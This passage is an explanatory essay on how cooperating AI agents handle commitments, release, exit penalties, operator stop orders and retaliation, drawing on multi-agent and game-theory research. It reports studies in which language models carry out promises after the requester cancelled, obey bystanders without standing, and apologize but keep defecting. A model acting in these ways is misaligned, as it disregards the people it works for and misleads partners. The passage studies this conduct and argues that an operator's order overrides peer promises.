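B would be harder to replace than a broker. One broker can do another's job once it has a name and an address, but a new agent needs B's unfinished code and B's reasons for writing it that way. If these existed only in B's context, they may be gone. B should therefore save its work and notes from the start, somewhere A can read them.

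Partners can also act before anyone drops out. Kaminka, Yakir and colleagues (2007) point out in *Towards Collaborative Task and Team Maintenance* that most teamwork programs react only after something has failed. When robots follow a leader, the leader can keep reporting its position so that the followers adjust before the gap grows too wide. Kaminka and colleagues apply the same idea to the team itself, which members maintain while they work, for example by recruiting an agent or merging with another team. They report significantly better performance in every setting they tried. For A and B, this could mean a short status message every few minutes, so that A would notice a crash within minutes, perhaps before moving any orders.

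Research on ad hoc teamwork goes further by dropping the assumption that the members know each other, so an agent has to cooperate with partners it has never trained with. Most of this work keeps the number of teammates fixed, according to *A Survey of Ad Hoc Teamwork Research* (2022), and letting it vary makes the problem harder. *Towards Open Ad Hoc Teamwork Using Graph-based Policy Learning* (2020) defines the version in which teammates come and go. Each teammate's behavior depends on its type, which the learning agent can't see. At every step, the current situation and everyone's actions determine the probabilities of what happens next, including who will be present.

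*A General Learning Framework for Open Ad Hoc Teamwork (2022)* tests a learning agent in three games where teammates can leave. In two of them, the game removes each teammate after a fixed lifetime, and the teammate can return later from a queue. In the third, an agent leaves only when an opponent shoots it. The learning agent trains in small groups and is then tested in larger ones, such as five agents after training with at most three.

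These agents learn to keep working with whichever teammates are present, as A would have to if a stranger replaced B. But they have no agreement with the teammates that vanish, so they can't ask them to honor one or be released from it. *The Collaboration Gap* (2025) brings ad hoc teamwork to language models, which can at least talk to a new partner in ordinary language without agreeing on a protocol first, so A could brief B's replacement.

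### How stubborn an agent should be

The computer scientists Anand Rao and Michael Georgeff distinguished three commitment strategies in 1991. A blindly committed agent keeps an intention until it believes it has succeeded. A single-minded agent also stops if it no longer believes success is possible. An open-minded agent keeps the intention only while it still has the goal.

In the decision model, a blindly committed A would keep asking B forever. A single-minded A would do nearly as badly. After B has failed to answer three times, B might still answer, and A would still have an even chance of succeeding alone, so A would have no reason to believe the goal impossible and would continue at an average loss. Only an open-minded A can stop because the goal is no longer worth the effort.

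*Persistence, Intention, and Commitment* (Cohen and Levesque, 1990) defines a persistent goal for a single agent that is close to single-minded, and so is the joint version. A and B would therefore need an escape condition such as "neither of us has sent three unanswered requests". Without one, their agreement can require them to keep the goal even when they calculate that dropping it would be better.

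An open-minded agent also has to decide how often to reconsider. In Kinny and Georgeff's experiments, agents scored points by filling holes that appeared and disappeared on a grid. The advantage of bold agents, which never reconsidered a plan, shrank and could reverse as the grid changed faster, because a bold agent would keep heading for a hole that had already gone. A's migration changes slowly between messages, so A can reasonably reconsider only when a request times out, B writes to the log or a deadline passes.

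### Persistence and the sunk-cost error

Székely and Michael reported in 2018 that people kept playing an increasingly dull game for longer when they believed their partner had put effort into it. The players may have felt they owed their partner something, since the partner's effort didn't make the game less dull.

The presence of other people seems to affect commitment even when there is no joint goal. In *Spontaneous coordination with self-commitment*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2025) had people move across a grid to either of two equally good destinations, with a bonus for taking few steps. Partway there, an unexpected drift pushed them closer to the other destination. In an earlier experiment, most people had kept going to their first choice even though it was now farther away. The new study consisted of four experiments with 50 participants each, who played alone, next to a program,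 next to another person, or with someone sitting behind them reading a book.

All three kinds of company made people more likely to stick to their original destination. When somebody else was playing on the same grid, they also avoided the other player's destination and took longer to reveal their own, although the researchers had told them they could ignore the other player. The person reading the book didn't delay them in this way. Perhaps people persist in company because they want to look consistent or are used to making themselves predictable to others. The players had separate tasks, so the study doesn't show that anyone felt bound to a partner.

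By the terms of the game, these people made a mistake. Continuing took extra steps, and they couldn't get back the steps they had already taken. Persisting because of effort one can't get back is the sunk-cost error. A makes the same error if it sends B a fourth request because it would be a shame to waste the first three. Those three requests matter only as evidence, since B's silence makes it less likely that B is recoverable.

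Past work can still be a good reason to continue if it has reduced the work that remains. Suppose B is gone, and A has already used 2 units of effort writing part of the client. If that code works, finishing alone takes 4 more units instead of 6, so continuing has an expected net value of 0.5 × 10 − 4 = 1 and A should go on. If the code is unusable, finishing still takes 6 units and A should stop, even though it has already used the same 2 units. A can check its decision by asking whether an agent taking over the job now, with the files as they are, would choose to continue.

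That test still leaves out what others expect of A. Cheng and colleagues suggest that commitment to one's own goals may have grown out of coordination with others, who benefit from a predictable partner even if it sometimes takes the longer route. B is worse off if A drops the client every time the estimate falls slightly below zero and picks it up again an hour later. A can avoid most of this by telling B at the start how many times it will ask, how far apart, and what it will do if B doesn't answer the last request. If B comes back late, it will then know whether A is still working on the change.

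## Who can release a commitment, and how

After three unanswered messages, A may decide to stop working on the change, but it may still owe someone the migration, and B may still owe A the client. Computer scientists who design agreements between programs record each obligation as a separate commitment, naming one agent that owes it and another that can waive it.

### Cancelling and releasing

Singh (1999), in *An ontology for commitments in multiagent systems*, writes a commitment as C(x, y, G, p). The debtor x owes it to the creditor y to make the condition p true. G is the context group, which contains both agents, supplies the norms they work under and settles their disputes. For A and B, it could be the company whose database they are changing. B's half of the agreement is then:

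```
C(B, A, company, "a client that reads the new layout is in use")
```

Singh requires the condition to be true, not just believed. If A and B both believe a false report that the client works, their joint persistent goal ends, but under this definition B still owes A the client.

Singh lists six operations on a commitment.

| Operation | Who performs it | In the example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Create | Usually the debtor | B tells A, "I'll write the client" |
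| Discharge | The debtor | B gets a matching client into use |
| Cancel | The debtor, within the group's policies | B tells A that it is quitting |
| Release | The creditor or the group | A tells B that it need not finish |
| Delegate | The new debtor or the group | Agent C takes over B's debt |
| Assign | The creditor, if authorized, or the group | A, about to shut down, transfers its claim on the client to the user |

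Whether B cancels or A releases B, A ends up without a client. In a release, A has chosen to do without it, but in a cancellation, B has excused itself from work it should have done. If a log records only "task ended", nobody can tell from it whether A has a complaint.

Singh lets the group set a policy for cancelling commitments, because agents that could never back out would be too rigid, while a commitment that the debtor could cancel on a whim would be pointless. The policy can rule out cancelling, allow it at will, or attach a condition, such as requiring the debtor to cancel some other commitment first. Gilbert's concurrence condition is stricter, since it normally requires the other partners to agree.

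Later versions add a trigger. Singh (2019), in *Service-Oriented Computing*, writes C(debtor, creditor, antecedent, consequent), meaning that the debtor owes the creditor the consequent once the antecedent holds. Suppose B promised to write the client if A moved the customer records first. *A First-Order Formalization of Commitments and Goals for Planning* sets out the possible states of such a commitment, and the table applies them to B's promise.

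| State | When B's promise is in it |
| --- | --- |
| Conditional | B has promised, but A hasn't moved the customer records |
| Detached | A has moved them, so B now owes the client outright |
| Pending | The agents have suspended the promise and may reactivate it |
| Satisfied | A matching client is in use |
| Expired | A can no longer move the records as agreed |
| Terminated | A has released B, or B cancelled while the promise was still conditional |
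| Violated | B cancelled after A had moved the records |

B can therefore end the promise by sending "I'm quitting" before A moves the records, but B violates the promise by sending the same message afterwards. Scanlon's weaker duty is similar, because a warning is enough only if it comes before A has something to lose.

### What B's withdrawal does to A's debts

In a joint goal, each partner is both debtor and creditor, and A and B are also accountable to a user. If the user asked each of them directly for its half of the change, there are four commitments, because each agent has one to its partner and one to the user.

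| Debtor | Creditor | What the debtor owes | Who can release the debtor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| B | A | The client | A |
| A | B | The migration | B |
| B | User | The client | The user |
| A | User | The migration | The user |

When B says it is quitting, it cancels the first commitment. The second stays open, because B hasn't said that A may stop. B probably has no further use for the migration, though, and its message may count as a release if it says something like "don't move the orders on my account". If B has only gone silent, it hasn't released anyone.

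A can avoid this problem by making its promise conditional. If A promised to move the orders once B's client was ready, and the client will never be ready, A's promise expires without B having to say anything. But if A owes the migration only after B finishes the client, and B owes the client only after A finishes the migration, neither ever has to start. They could instead alternate smaller steps, where A first moves the customer records, B then builds a client that reads them, and A moves the orders last.

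Neither B's withdrawal nor a release by B affects what A owes the user. If A and B agree to cancel the work, they release only each other. A must therefore tell the user what happened and ask whether to find another partner, go on alone or undo the work. If the user replies, "Forget the new client", A should also ask what to do about the records it has already moved, because the user has waived the new client but probably not the ability to read every customer's records.

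If the user gave A the whole job and A brought B in, A may owe the user the client as well as the migration. Under Singh's 2019 account of delegation, the original debtor remains ultimately responsible, so A would have to find someone else to write the client or ask the user to release A from that commitment. B can't leave by announcing that C will write the client. Under Singh's 1999 rules, the new debtor or the group must make that transfer, and B still owes A the client until one of them does.

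When agents delegate work that was delegated to them, it becomes hard to see which commitments are at risk if one agent leaves. *A Responsibility-Centered Coordination Mechanism for Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a mechanism that creates a record for each delegation, with an identifier, a version number, the two agents, the requested outcome, the current state and what each party must do in that state. The live records form a graph that also shows which commitments depend on which others. If A's commitment to the user depends on B's commitment to A, and B's commitment fails, A can immediately look up the affected commitment to the user without any agent having to see the whole plan.

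### Leaving for a price

One possible cancellation policy is to require a payment. Sandholm and Lesser (2001), in *Leveled Commitment Contracts and Strategic Breach*, proposed contracts in which two self-interested agents agree on a price for the work and a penalty for each side. Either can leave at any time by paying its penalty to the other. The size of the penalty determines how binding the contract is, from hardly a commitment when it is zero to binding in practice when it is very high.

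The alternative to a penalty is to list the events that would excuse each party, much like the escape condition in a joint persistent goal. Sandholm and Lesser give three reasons why this is hard for automated agents. Their owners often can't foresee all the events, and there can be too many combinations of events to list. An event may also be visible to only one party, which then has a reason to lie about it. For example, if B says that its operator has reassigned it, A may have no way to check, but A doesn't need to check if B has to pay a penalty for leaving.

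The figures from the decision about how often to ask B back can be used to show when a penalty makes leaving efficient. With B, the change was worth 6 to A after subtracting effort. Without B, A's best option was to drop the goal, which was worth 0, so A loses 6 when B leaves. Leaving is efficient for the two together only if B gains more than 6 elsewhere. The table shows what each gains or loses, compared with B staying, when the other job would give B 4 or 9 more than the client would.

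| B's penalty | Other job is worth 4 more | Other job is worth 9 more |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | B leaves: B +2, A −4 | B leaves: B +7, A −4 |
| 6 | B stays | B leaves: B +3, A 0 |
| 12 | B stays | B stays |

A penalty of 6 gives the right result in both columns, because B leaves only when it can compensate A fully and still gain. With a penalty of 2, B leaves even for the smaller gain, and the pair is worse off by 2. With a penalty of 12, B stays even when leaving would make the pair better off by 3.

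The right penalty changes as the work goes on. If A can hire the replacement from the earlier example, which is worth 3, A loses only 3 and the penalty should fall to match. If failure now requires cleanup worth 3, A's loss rises to 8.2. Sandholm and Lesser allow penalties to change over time, although they analyse fixed ones. In later work by Lesser and a colleague (2011), the parties negotiate the penalty together with the price.

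Paid exit can also make an agreement possible when the two sides can't agree on a binding contract. In an example from the 2001 paper, a contractor needs a job done and expects its cheapest other offer to fall anywhere between 0 and 100, with an average of 50. The worker expects its best other job to pay anywhere between 0 and 110, with an average of 55. The contractor won't commit to paying more than 50 and the worker won't commit to accepting less than 55, so no binding price is acceptable to both.

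The contractor and the worker can agree on a price of 52.5, with a penalty for leaving of 30 for the contractor and 20 for the worker. The worker decides first whether to leave. If the worker stays, the contractor leaves when it can get the job done elsewhere for less than 22.5, which happens 22.5% of the time. About 39% of these contracts end early, but both parties do better on average. Counting penalties, the contractor pays about 45.8 instead of 50, and the worker earns about 61.7 instead of 55.

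The worker leaves only if an outside job pays more than about 87, even though anything above 72.5 would cover its penalty, because if it stays, the contractor might leave and pay it 30. Agents that wait like this can end up keeping a contract that both would be better off without. Sandholm and Lesser prove that their contracts can help despite this behaviour. The proof assumes that each party knows how likely the other's possible outside offers are, and A would rarely know that about B.

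The penalty goes to A, so it doesn't help customers who can't read their orders. A penalty that is efficient for the two agents can be far too low once the user's losses are counted.

One objection is that a price can replace the obligation. If B has promised the client, it needs A's release, or at least a good reason, to leave, but if it has promised either the client or 6 units, it can keep its word by paying. An agent that used to ask its partner before leaving may compare prices instead. A low penalty could then make departures more common than no penalty would, because B no longer has to justify itself.

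That isn't necessarily bad if A agreed to the price and 6 units make up for the loss, but it is bad if A accepted the penalty as a deterrent and B treats it as a fee. A also can't tell from the payment how far B got with the client, and even three-year-olds tend to tell a partner when they leave a game they agreed to play. A contract can require B to give notice and hand over its files as well as pay. It can also rule out paid exit for some duties, such as keeping customers' records readable.

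### Six models and a cancelled promise

All of these rules depend on an agent being able to tell a release from a remark by someone with no authority to give one. Wei and colleagues tested this in October 2026 with simulated office chats. In a typical chat, Alice asks a shared assistant to book a meeting room once an agenda is final, and the assistant promises to do so. Later somebody cancels, other colleagues chat and ask small questions, and then a notice appears that the agenda is final.

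A person has standing if they are the creditor, if the creditor has named them to decide, or if the operator's policy gives them the power. Job title alone doesn't give anyone standing. If Alice names a junior colleague to decide on her request, that colleague has standing even though a manager may not.

Wei and colleagues wrote fifteen situations. In one, nobody cancels. In others, the creditor, a delegate, a manager, a peer or a bot cancels, sometimes only by hinting. In still others, someone reports second-hand that Alice has cancelled, claims that the action is impossible, or tells the assistant to go ahead after Alice really has cancelled. Combining these situations with eight kinds of promise, three wordings, two delays, and the presence or absence of an explicit policy gives 1,440 episodes. The results come from the 1,080 episodes that the team hadn't used to tune its prompts.

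The test separates two errors. An override is carrying out a promise after someone with standing has released it. An unauthorized release is dropping a promise, without checking with the creditor, because someone without standing said to. An assistant that never dropped a promise would avoid the second error but always commit the first, so the two rates need to be read together. The table gives percentages of runs without a policy.

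| Model | Dropped the promise though nobody cancelled | Carried it out after the creditor cancelled directly | Dropped it unchecked on the word of someone without standing | Obeyed a bystander's "go ahead after all" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 8 | 69 | 18 | 94 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 8 | 39 | 19 | 100 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 64 | 39 | 61 | 67 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 31 | 0 | 64 | 72 |
| gpt-6-luna | 36 | 8 | 58 | 72 |
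| gpt-6.1-sol | 17 | 0 | 28 | 8 |

The first column shows how many dropped promises are due to forgetting. Llama drops promises about as often when nobody has cancelled as when the wrong person has, so its 61% is weak evidence of whom it obeys. All of gpt-6.1-sol's 17% comes from a flaw in the test. One kind of promise was to post an announcement, but Alice never supplied the text, so the model asked her for it instead of inventing it.

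The two Qwen models made opposite mistakes. The smaller one accepted Alice's cancellation and then booked the room anyway. The larger one never did that, but it dropped the promise in 89% of runs after a peer directly cancelled. gpt-6.1-sol dropped it in 83% of those runs, but its overall rate was only 28% because it usually checked with Alice when a peer only hinted at a cancellation or when the message came from a bot. The sender's rank affected how it treated hints. It dropped the promise after 86% of hints from a manager but only 22% of hints from a peer.

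The percentages for a single situation are based on 36 runs per model, so small differences between them mean little. The gap between the two Qwen models is far too large to be noise, but the models also ran at different numerical precision and on different servers.

Wei and colleagues then added a one-paragraph policy under which only the requester or someone the requester names can cancel, managers have no such power by default, and the assistant should check other cancellations with the requester. Unauthorized releases fell from 64% to 21% for Qwen3.8-27B and from 28% to 1% for gpt-6.1-sol. The policy hardly reduced Qwen3.5-9B's overrides, in which a model carries out a promise even though Alice or her delegate has released it, directly or by a hint. That model's override rate fell only from 67% to 62%, and gpt-6-luna's rose from 21% to 49%. Perhaps the rule about who can't cancel also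 made gpt-6-luna less willing to accept valid cancellations.

### Why a ledger needs a status and a rule

Wei and colleagues tested a possible fix without the policy, adding to every message a note that described the open commitment and named its creditor. Unauthorized releases fell for five of the six models, but overrides rose from 53% to 74% for Gemma, from 32% to 47% for Llama and from 21% to 37% for gpt-6-luna. The rise is clear only for Gemma, since the other two models' margins of error with and without the note overlap. After Alice cancelled, the note still listed the commitment to her as open, and these models acted on the note.

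When the note also recorded a valid release, overrides dropped to 32% for Gemma and 3% for gpt-6-luna, but didn't drop for Llama. A record of whom the assistant owes can therefore reduce one error but increase the other if nobody updates it after a release. The shared logs and intention stores that A and B might use carry the same risk.

Those notes came from the experimenters, who knew who had really cancelled. In the next test, five of the models kept their own ledgers, using one tool to add promises and another to mark them released, done or on hold. Without the policy, overrides fell from 67% to 6% for Qwen3.5-9B and from 53% to 4% for Gemma. But when someone with no standing tried to release a promise, the models recorded the release in 42% to 85% of cases and then acted on it. For Gemma, unauthorized releases beyond ordinary forgetting rose from 11% to 55%.

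The ledger helps a model keep track of what has happened to a promise, and the policy specifies which messages count. The table gives strict accuracy, the share of runs that a model handled correctly. To handle a run correctly, a model also had to tell Alice if it acted on what her delegate said.

| Model | Policy alone (%) | Policy and ledger (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 44 | 48 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 63 | 73 |
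| Gemma-4-12B | 59 | 67 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 35 | 40 |
| gpt-6-luna | 49 | 83 |

All five improved, but only gpt-6-luna's gain is larger than the margin of error. The accuracy figures may be slightly too high, because gpt-6.1-sol judged whether the assistant had told Alice, and it counted more messages as telling her than the human annotator did.

Letting models reason before they answered was no substitute for the policy. Without the policy, reasoning cut Gemma's overrides from 53% to 9% but raised its unauthorized releases (again beyond ordinary forgetting) from 11% to 46%.

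The study tests promises to people, not joint goals between agents. Alice owes the assistant nothing in return, and there is nothing to undo because the assistant never booked the room. Only Alice answers questions, and she answers truthfully, whereas B might not answer at all. We don't know how often models would make the same errors with a partner that also owes them something.

The design of the ledger does carry over. After B has quit and told A not to continue on its account, A's entries might read:

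```
#1  B owes A: the client            cancelled by B at 14:10
#2  A owes B: the migration         released by B at 14:10
#3  A owes the user: the migration  on hold, asked user at 14:12
```

Each entry has its own status and the name of whoever changed it. If an agent kept a single entry for the whole project, marking it either open or closed would be wrong, because some commitments would still be open and others closed.

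### What agent-to-agent protocols record

Agents from different companies need a common format for such entries. Agent2Agent (A2A) is a widely supported protocol for giving tasks to other agents. Google released it in April 2025, and version 1.0 became final in March 2026 (Ghumare, 2026, *A2A v1.0*). A task has nine possible states, four of them final. The table uses the definitions in Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1* and adds how B's task might reach each one.

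| Final state | Definition | How B's task could get there |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Completed | The task finished successfully | B finishes the client, or wrongly reports that it has |
| Failed | The task finished with an error | B crashes, and some other program is left to report it |
| Canceled | Canceled before completion | A calls it off |
| Rejected | The agent decided not to perform it, at the start or later | The task is impossible, B's operator reassigns it, or B takes a better offer |

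A2A's terms are the reverse of Singh's. The agent that asked for the work sends the cancel request, so when A cancels B's task, Singh would call that a release. When B backs out, Singh would call that cancelling, and A2A's closest term is "rejected".

"Rejected" also covers both an agent that can't continue and one that won't. A needs to know which, because B may be worth asking back if someone can remove the obstacle. B can give its reason in the message attached to the status, but the format has no separate field for the reason or for who ended the task. A cancel request can carry extra information in a general-purpose field, though Google Cloud's *Method* page for another of its services requires the body of that request to be empty. A ledger built from the task states alone would therefore not show who changed each status, and Wei and colleagues found the status and that person's identity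 together to be the most useful information.

The cancel request requires permission to access the service. This permission lets the caller use the service, but it doesn't establish that B owes the client to the caller, so it doesn't give the caller standing to release B from the commitment.

A final state can't change. Ghumare notes that sending a further message to a finished task, or trying to cancel it, produces an error. If B rejects the client and then becomes free again, A has to open a new task, and can refer to the old one in its message so that B knows which client A means. If B crashes and nothing reports it, the last recorded state may remain "working". A would then have to rely on the time of the last update and its own deadline.

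A2A tasks also run in one direction, from the agent that requests work to the agent that does it. A and B would need one task for the client and another for the migration, and rejecting the first doesn't change the state of the second. Singh likewise treats the two commitments as separate. If the partners want one to lapse when the other does, they have to agree on that themselves.

### When A's operator orders it to stop

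Suppose A and B work for different companies, and A's operator tells it to stop the migration immediately. B is still writing the client and hasn't released A. A still owes B the migration under the creditor rule, but its operator has forbidden it to continue.

Wei and colleagues point out that earlier research mostly ranks conflicting instructions by their privilege level or the user's authority. They argue that rank is the wrong test for whether a promise still stands. Rank can still be used to decide what A may do next, because A can change the database only with the access its operator gave it, and so couldn't promise B more than that access allowed. A should stop, and record that it has cancelled its commitment to B, not that B has released it. It may then owe B a warning, its notes or an agreed penalty.

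If a promise to a partner were a good enough reason to keep running, agents would be very hard to control, because two of them could make themselves unstoppable by promising each other never to stop. The operator may also know something A doesn't, for instance that the migration is exposing customers' records.

Stopping immediately can still do damage, because the database is in two layouts. A should explain this to its operator and ask for permission to move the customer records back. If the operator refuses, A leaves them where they are. The harm to customers is a reason to object, and the operator is responsible for that harm, but A's promise to B doesn't give A the authority to overrule the order.

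If A and B work for the same company, that company is the context group in Singh's sense and can release both agents from their commitments to each other. If they work for different companies, A's operator can stop A but can't waive B's claim. The partners can prepare for this by writing into their agreement that either may leave on its operator's order, as long as it tells the other straight away.

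A also has to know that the order is real. If B writes, "Your operator wants you to stop", A has only a second-hand report. It can pause the migration while it checks, provided that pausing does no harm, and leave the commitment open in its ledger. It should be more careful about restarting than about pausing. In the office test, five of the six models without a policy usually obeyed a bystander who told them to go ahead with something Alice had cancelled, and most acted at once, before the agreed condition had been met. If A's operator has stopped the migration, A shouldn't restart it just because B says it's fine to continue.

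## Responding to deliberate defection

Suppose A's records do show that B could have written the client but left for the money. A could stop cooperating with B for good, retaliate once and then resume cooperating, find another partner, or accept an apology. Game theorists compare such policies in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where two players repeatedly face the same temptation to defect.

Say A and B have agreed to ship a change together every week. Each week, each either does its part (cooperates) or takes other work (defects), without knowing the other's choice. They score as follows.

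| | B cooperates | B defects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A cooperates | 3 each | A 0, B 5 |
| A defects | A 5, B 0 | 1 each |

In any one week, B scores more by defecting, whatever A does (5 instead of 3 if A cooperates, or 1 instead of 0 if A defects). The same is true for A. If neither looks beyond the current week, both defect and score 1 each, although each would have scored 3 if both had cooperated.

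### Retaliating forever

Under grim trigger, the harshest policy, an agent cooperates until its partner defects once, then defects in every later week. Whether the threat works depends on how much B cares about the future. The discount factor δ is the value to B of a point next week relative to a point this week. It can also stand for the chance that there will be a next week.

```
keep cooperating:  3 + 3δ + 3δ² + ...  =  3 / (1 − δ)
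defect now:        5 +  δ +  δ² + ...  =  5 + δ / (1 − δ)
```

B gains nothing by defecting when 3 ≥ 5(1 − δ) + δ, that is, when δ is at least 0.5. If the chance of another week is lower than that, the threat is too weak to stop B from taking the 5.

Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) prove a general version of this result in *CoopEval*. An equilibrium is a set of choices from which no player gains by deviating alone. Threats like this one can sustain any outcome that is better for every player than an equilibrium of the game played once, as long as the game is likely enough to continue. But defecting every week is still an equilibrium. If A and B both start out defecting, neither can do better by changing alone, so the threat doesn't get cooperation started.

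Grim trigger also treats accidental failures the same as deliberate ones. If each agent fails to deliver by mistake in 1% of weeks, the first failure comes after about 50 weeks on average, and both agents defect permanently after that.

### Recovering from an accident

Under tit-for-tat, a milder strategy, an agent cooperates in the first week and then copies what its partner did the week before. The political scientist Robert Axelrod found it particularly effective in a tournament of computer programs. Because the punishment is shorter, B has to care more about the future to be deterred. If B defects once and then cooperates, it gains 2 points this week and loses 3 next week, so δ must be at least 2/3.

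Now suppose both agents play tit-for-tat and B's part fails one week because of a bug. The next week, A defects in response, while B cooperates because A did so the week before. The week after that, B defects and A cooperates. They keep alternating, each scoring 5 one week and 0 the next, for an average of 2.5 instead of 3. Another accident can restore cooperation or leave both defecting. If accidents are rare but keep happening, the long-run average falls to 2.25, the same as if both agents chose by tossing coins.

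*Hypothetical Minds* (2024), which tested language-model agents against partners of this kind, describes forgiveness as one way out of such cycles. An agent that plays generous tit-for-tat ignores a defection with some probability g and retaliates otherwise. With these scores, g can be at most one in three:

1. If B defects once, it gains 2 points that week.
2. A retaliates the next week with probability 1 − g, which costs B 3 points.
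3. The defection doesn't pay as long as 3(1 − g) ≥ 2, so g can't be more than 1/3.

B could also defect every week. It would then score 5 when A forgives and 1 when A doesn't. That averages 1 + 4g, which beats the 3 from cooperating only if g is above 1/2, so the limit of 1/3 covers both cases. This limit assumes that B values next week as much as this week. If B values next week only 0.8 times as much (δ = 0.8), A can forgive only one defection in six.

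When both agents forgive a third of the time, an accidental defection leads to two retaliations on average before they cooperate again. They should choose at random when to forgive, because if an agent forgave exactly every third defection, its partner could predict which one would go unpunished.

Contrite tit-for-tat restores cooperation more quickly. An agent that defected without provocation doesn't retaliate when its partner defects once in response. After B's bug, A defects once while B cooperates, and both cooperate from the third week on.

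Contrition works only if the agents agree on who was at fault. Suppose B delivers a working client, but A tests it on old data and records a defection. A retaliates and considers the matter settled. B sees this as an unprovoked defection and retaliates the following week, which A also sees as unprovoked. They then alternate retaliations, as they would under tit-for-tat. Generous tit-for-tat also ends this cycle, since an agent can forgive without agreeing about what happened. A contrite agent needs evidence that both sides accept, such as a test of the combined code, and it has to be able to tell defection from error.

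### Leaving, and what follows a defector

A can also end the partnership. Izquierdo and colleagues found that this option, which they called conditional dissociation, can support cooperation. In their model, a player may leave in response to what its partner did and then gets a new partner at random.

Suppose 80 agents cooperate and leave any partner that defects, and another 20 defect every week. Any agent without a partner immediately gets a new one. Some partnerships between cooperators also end for unrelated reasons, such as a finished contract. The table shows the long-run averages for two lengths of partnership.

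| Average length of a partnership between cooperators | Cooperators among agents looking for a partner | Weekly score of a defector | Weekly score of a cooperator |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 weeks | 35% | 2.4 | 2.7 |
| 2 weeks | 70% | 3.8 | 2.5 |

In the first row, leaving a defector works without retaliation. Cooperators who find each other stay together, so a defector looking for its next partner mostly meets other defectors. In the second row, so many cooperators are between partners that a serial defector does better than anyone else. Software agents may often be closer to the conditions in the second row, because jobs can be short and a replacement can start within seconds.

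The serial defector would do much worse if its record followed it. If every new partner knew what it had done and defected too, it would score 1 a week. But its operator might restart it under a new name, so the record has to be tied to something harder to replace, such as the operator's account.

Tewolde and colleagues tested how well language models use such records. Six models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, played four games in which each player gains by defecting while others cooperate. The researchers told each model to maximize its own points. In the table, 0 means everyone defects and 100 means everyone cooperates fully.

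| Rules of the game | Average score |
| --- | --- |
| One round only | 7 |
| Many rounds with the same partner | 59 |
| A new partner each round, with its recent record | 32 |
| The same, plus the records of its earlier partners | 23 |
| A mediator that can choose for the players | 70 |
| Contracts with payments that depend on what players do | 80 |

The models did no better with the longer record and may have done worse, though the difference is within the margin of error. In theory, the extra information should help. If B's record shows a defection, the next partner needs to know what B's own partner had done before to tell whether B was cheating or retaliating against a cheat.

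The models used the records to punish more than to reward. They defected 80% to 100% of the time against a partner that had defected in the previous round. They also cooperated less with a partner that had just cooperated than with one that had no record. *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026) reports a more encouraging result from a repeated prisoner's dilemma, where models cooperated more with partners that had a good reputation and with partners that played generously.

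Players in *CoopEval* changed partners at random and couldn't choose to leave. Contracts did best there, and they resemble the exit penalties that A and B could agree on before starting.

### How much an apology has to cost

Martinez-Vaquero, Han, Pereira and Lenaerts studied apology in evolutionary models, in which players tend to copy those who score higher. Players could agree beforehand to cooperate, with compensation due from anyone who broke the agreement. When the agreement failed, players with successful strategies took revenge by defecting in the remaining rounds. Once players could apologize by giving up part of their score, agreements could survive even frequent mistakes, but only if they gave up enough. Otherwise, a player could repeatedly defect and apologize.

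The scores for A and B show where such a threshold comes from. Suppose B can defect, give A some points in compensation, and have A treat the matter as settled. B gains 2 points from a defection, and A loses 3.

| B's payment | Does B profit from defecting and paying? | Is A as well off as before? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Yes, by 1 point | No, A is 2 points short |
| 2.5 | No, B loses half a point | No, A is half a point short |
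| 3 | No, B loses 1 point | Yes |

A payment above 2 is enough to deter B, but A should ask for 3 to recover its loss. If A notices only half of B's defections, the payment has to be above 4, because B pays only for the defections A notices.

B also has to prefer compensating A to losing A's cooperation. If A would otherwise defect forever, B would lose 2 points in every later week, a loss with a present value of 2δ / (1 − δ). This is at least 3 when δ is 0.6 or more. B should therefore be willing to compensate A fully when the partnership is likely to continue, and less willing when the job is nearly over.

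Han also co-wrote *From Apology to Action* (Ufeoshi, Di Stefano and colleagues, 2026), which tests whether language models mean their apologies in this practical sense. The researchers told two copies of the same model how the previous round of a prisoner's dilemma had gone. Each copy decided whether to send an apology of up to 30 words and gave a reason. After seeing each other's messages, both chose whether to cooperate in the next round. In a second experiment, an apologizing agent could also take over some of its partner's penalty.

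Mistral Large 3 apologized after its partner had exploited it, then continued to defect even when the partner cooperated. Claude Opus 4.8 apologized even after both sides had cooperated. An apology from either model is therefore weak evidence of who was at fault, which a contrite partner needs to know. Mutual cooperation followed when GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro had defected alone and offered compensation with its apology, but it did not follow when Claude or Mistral offered compensation with their apologies.

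In one version of the game, defecting alone saved an agent 2 penalty points and added 8 to its partner's total, so a payment of 3 would have removed the gain while leaving most of the damage. The test was also easy in some ways, because each model played only against itself and the experiment ended after the next choice. An agent that apologized and defected again could not be punished in a later round.

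### Whether language models forgive

The best-known early result comes from *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models* (Akata, Schulz and colleagues, 2023), in which GPT-4 played ten rounds against a program that defected in the first round and cooperated in all the others. GPT-4 never cooperated again after the defection. When the researchers told it that the other player sometimes made mistakes, it was cooperating again by the third round.

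The first result may not have been a grudge. When the researchers told GPT-4 in advance that the program would defect once and then cooperate, GPT-4 defected in every round, which earned it the most points. GPT-4 also knew how many rounds there were. Nobody can retaliate after the last round, so both players should defect in it. Since they will defect then anyway, neither can deter defection in the second-to-last round, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Later experiments often don't reveal which round is the last. *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (2025), for example, gave some of its games a 5% chance of ending after each turn.

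By contrast, *Nicer Than Humans* (2024) found that other early models (Llama 2, Llama 3 and GPT-3.5) were more inclined to cooperate than people are. *Playing Against the Machine* (2026) reviews both kinds of result and notes that GPT-4 didn't respond to changes in the chance of another round, which matters most to people in these games. The newer models in *CoopEval* didn't respond to it either when they kept the same partner. This is less worrying than it sounds, because Tewolde and colleagues tried chances of 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, and grim trigger needs only 0.5 to sustain cooperation with the payoffs of their prisoner's dilemma.

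*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) measures forgiveness as how often a model cooperates right after its opponent defects. It classifies a model as a strict reciprocator if it cooperates more than 60% of the time after its opponent cooperates and less than 10% of the time after its opponent defects. A grudge-holder cooperates less than 3% of the time after a defection.

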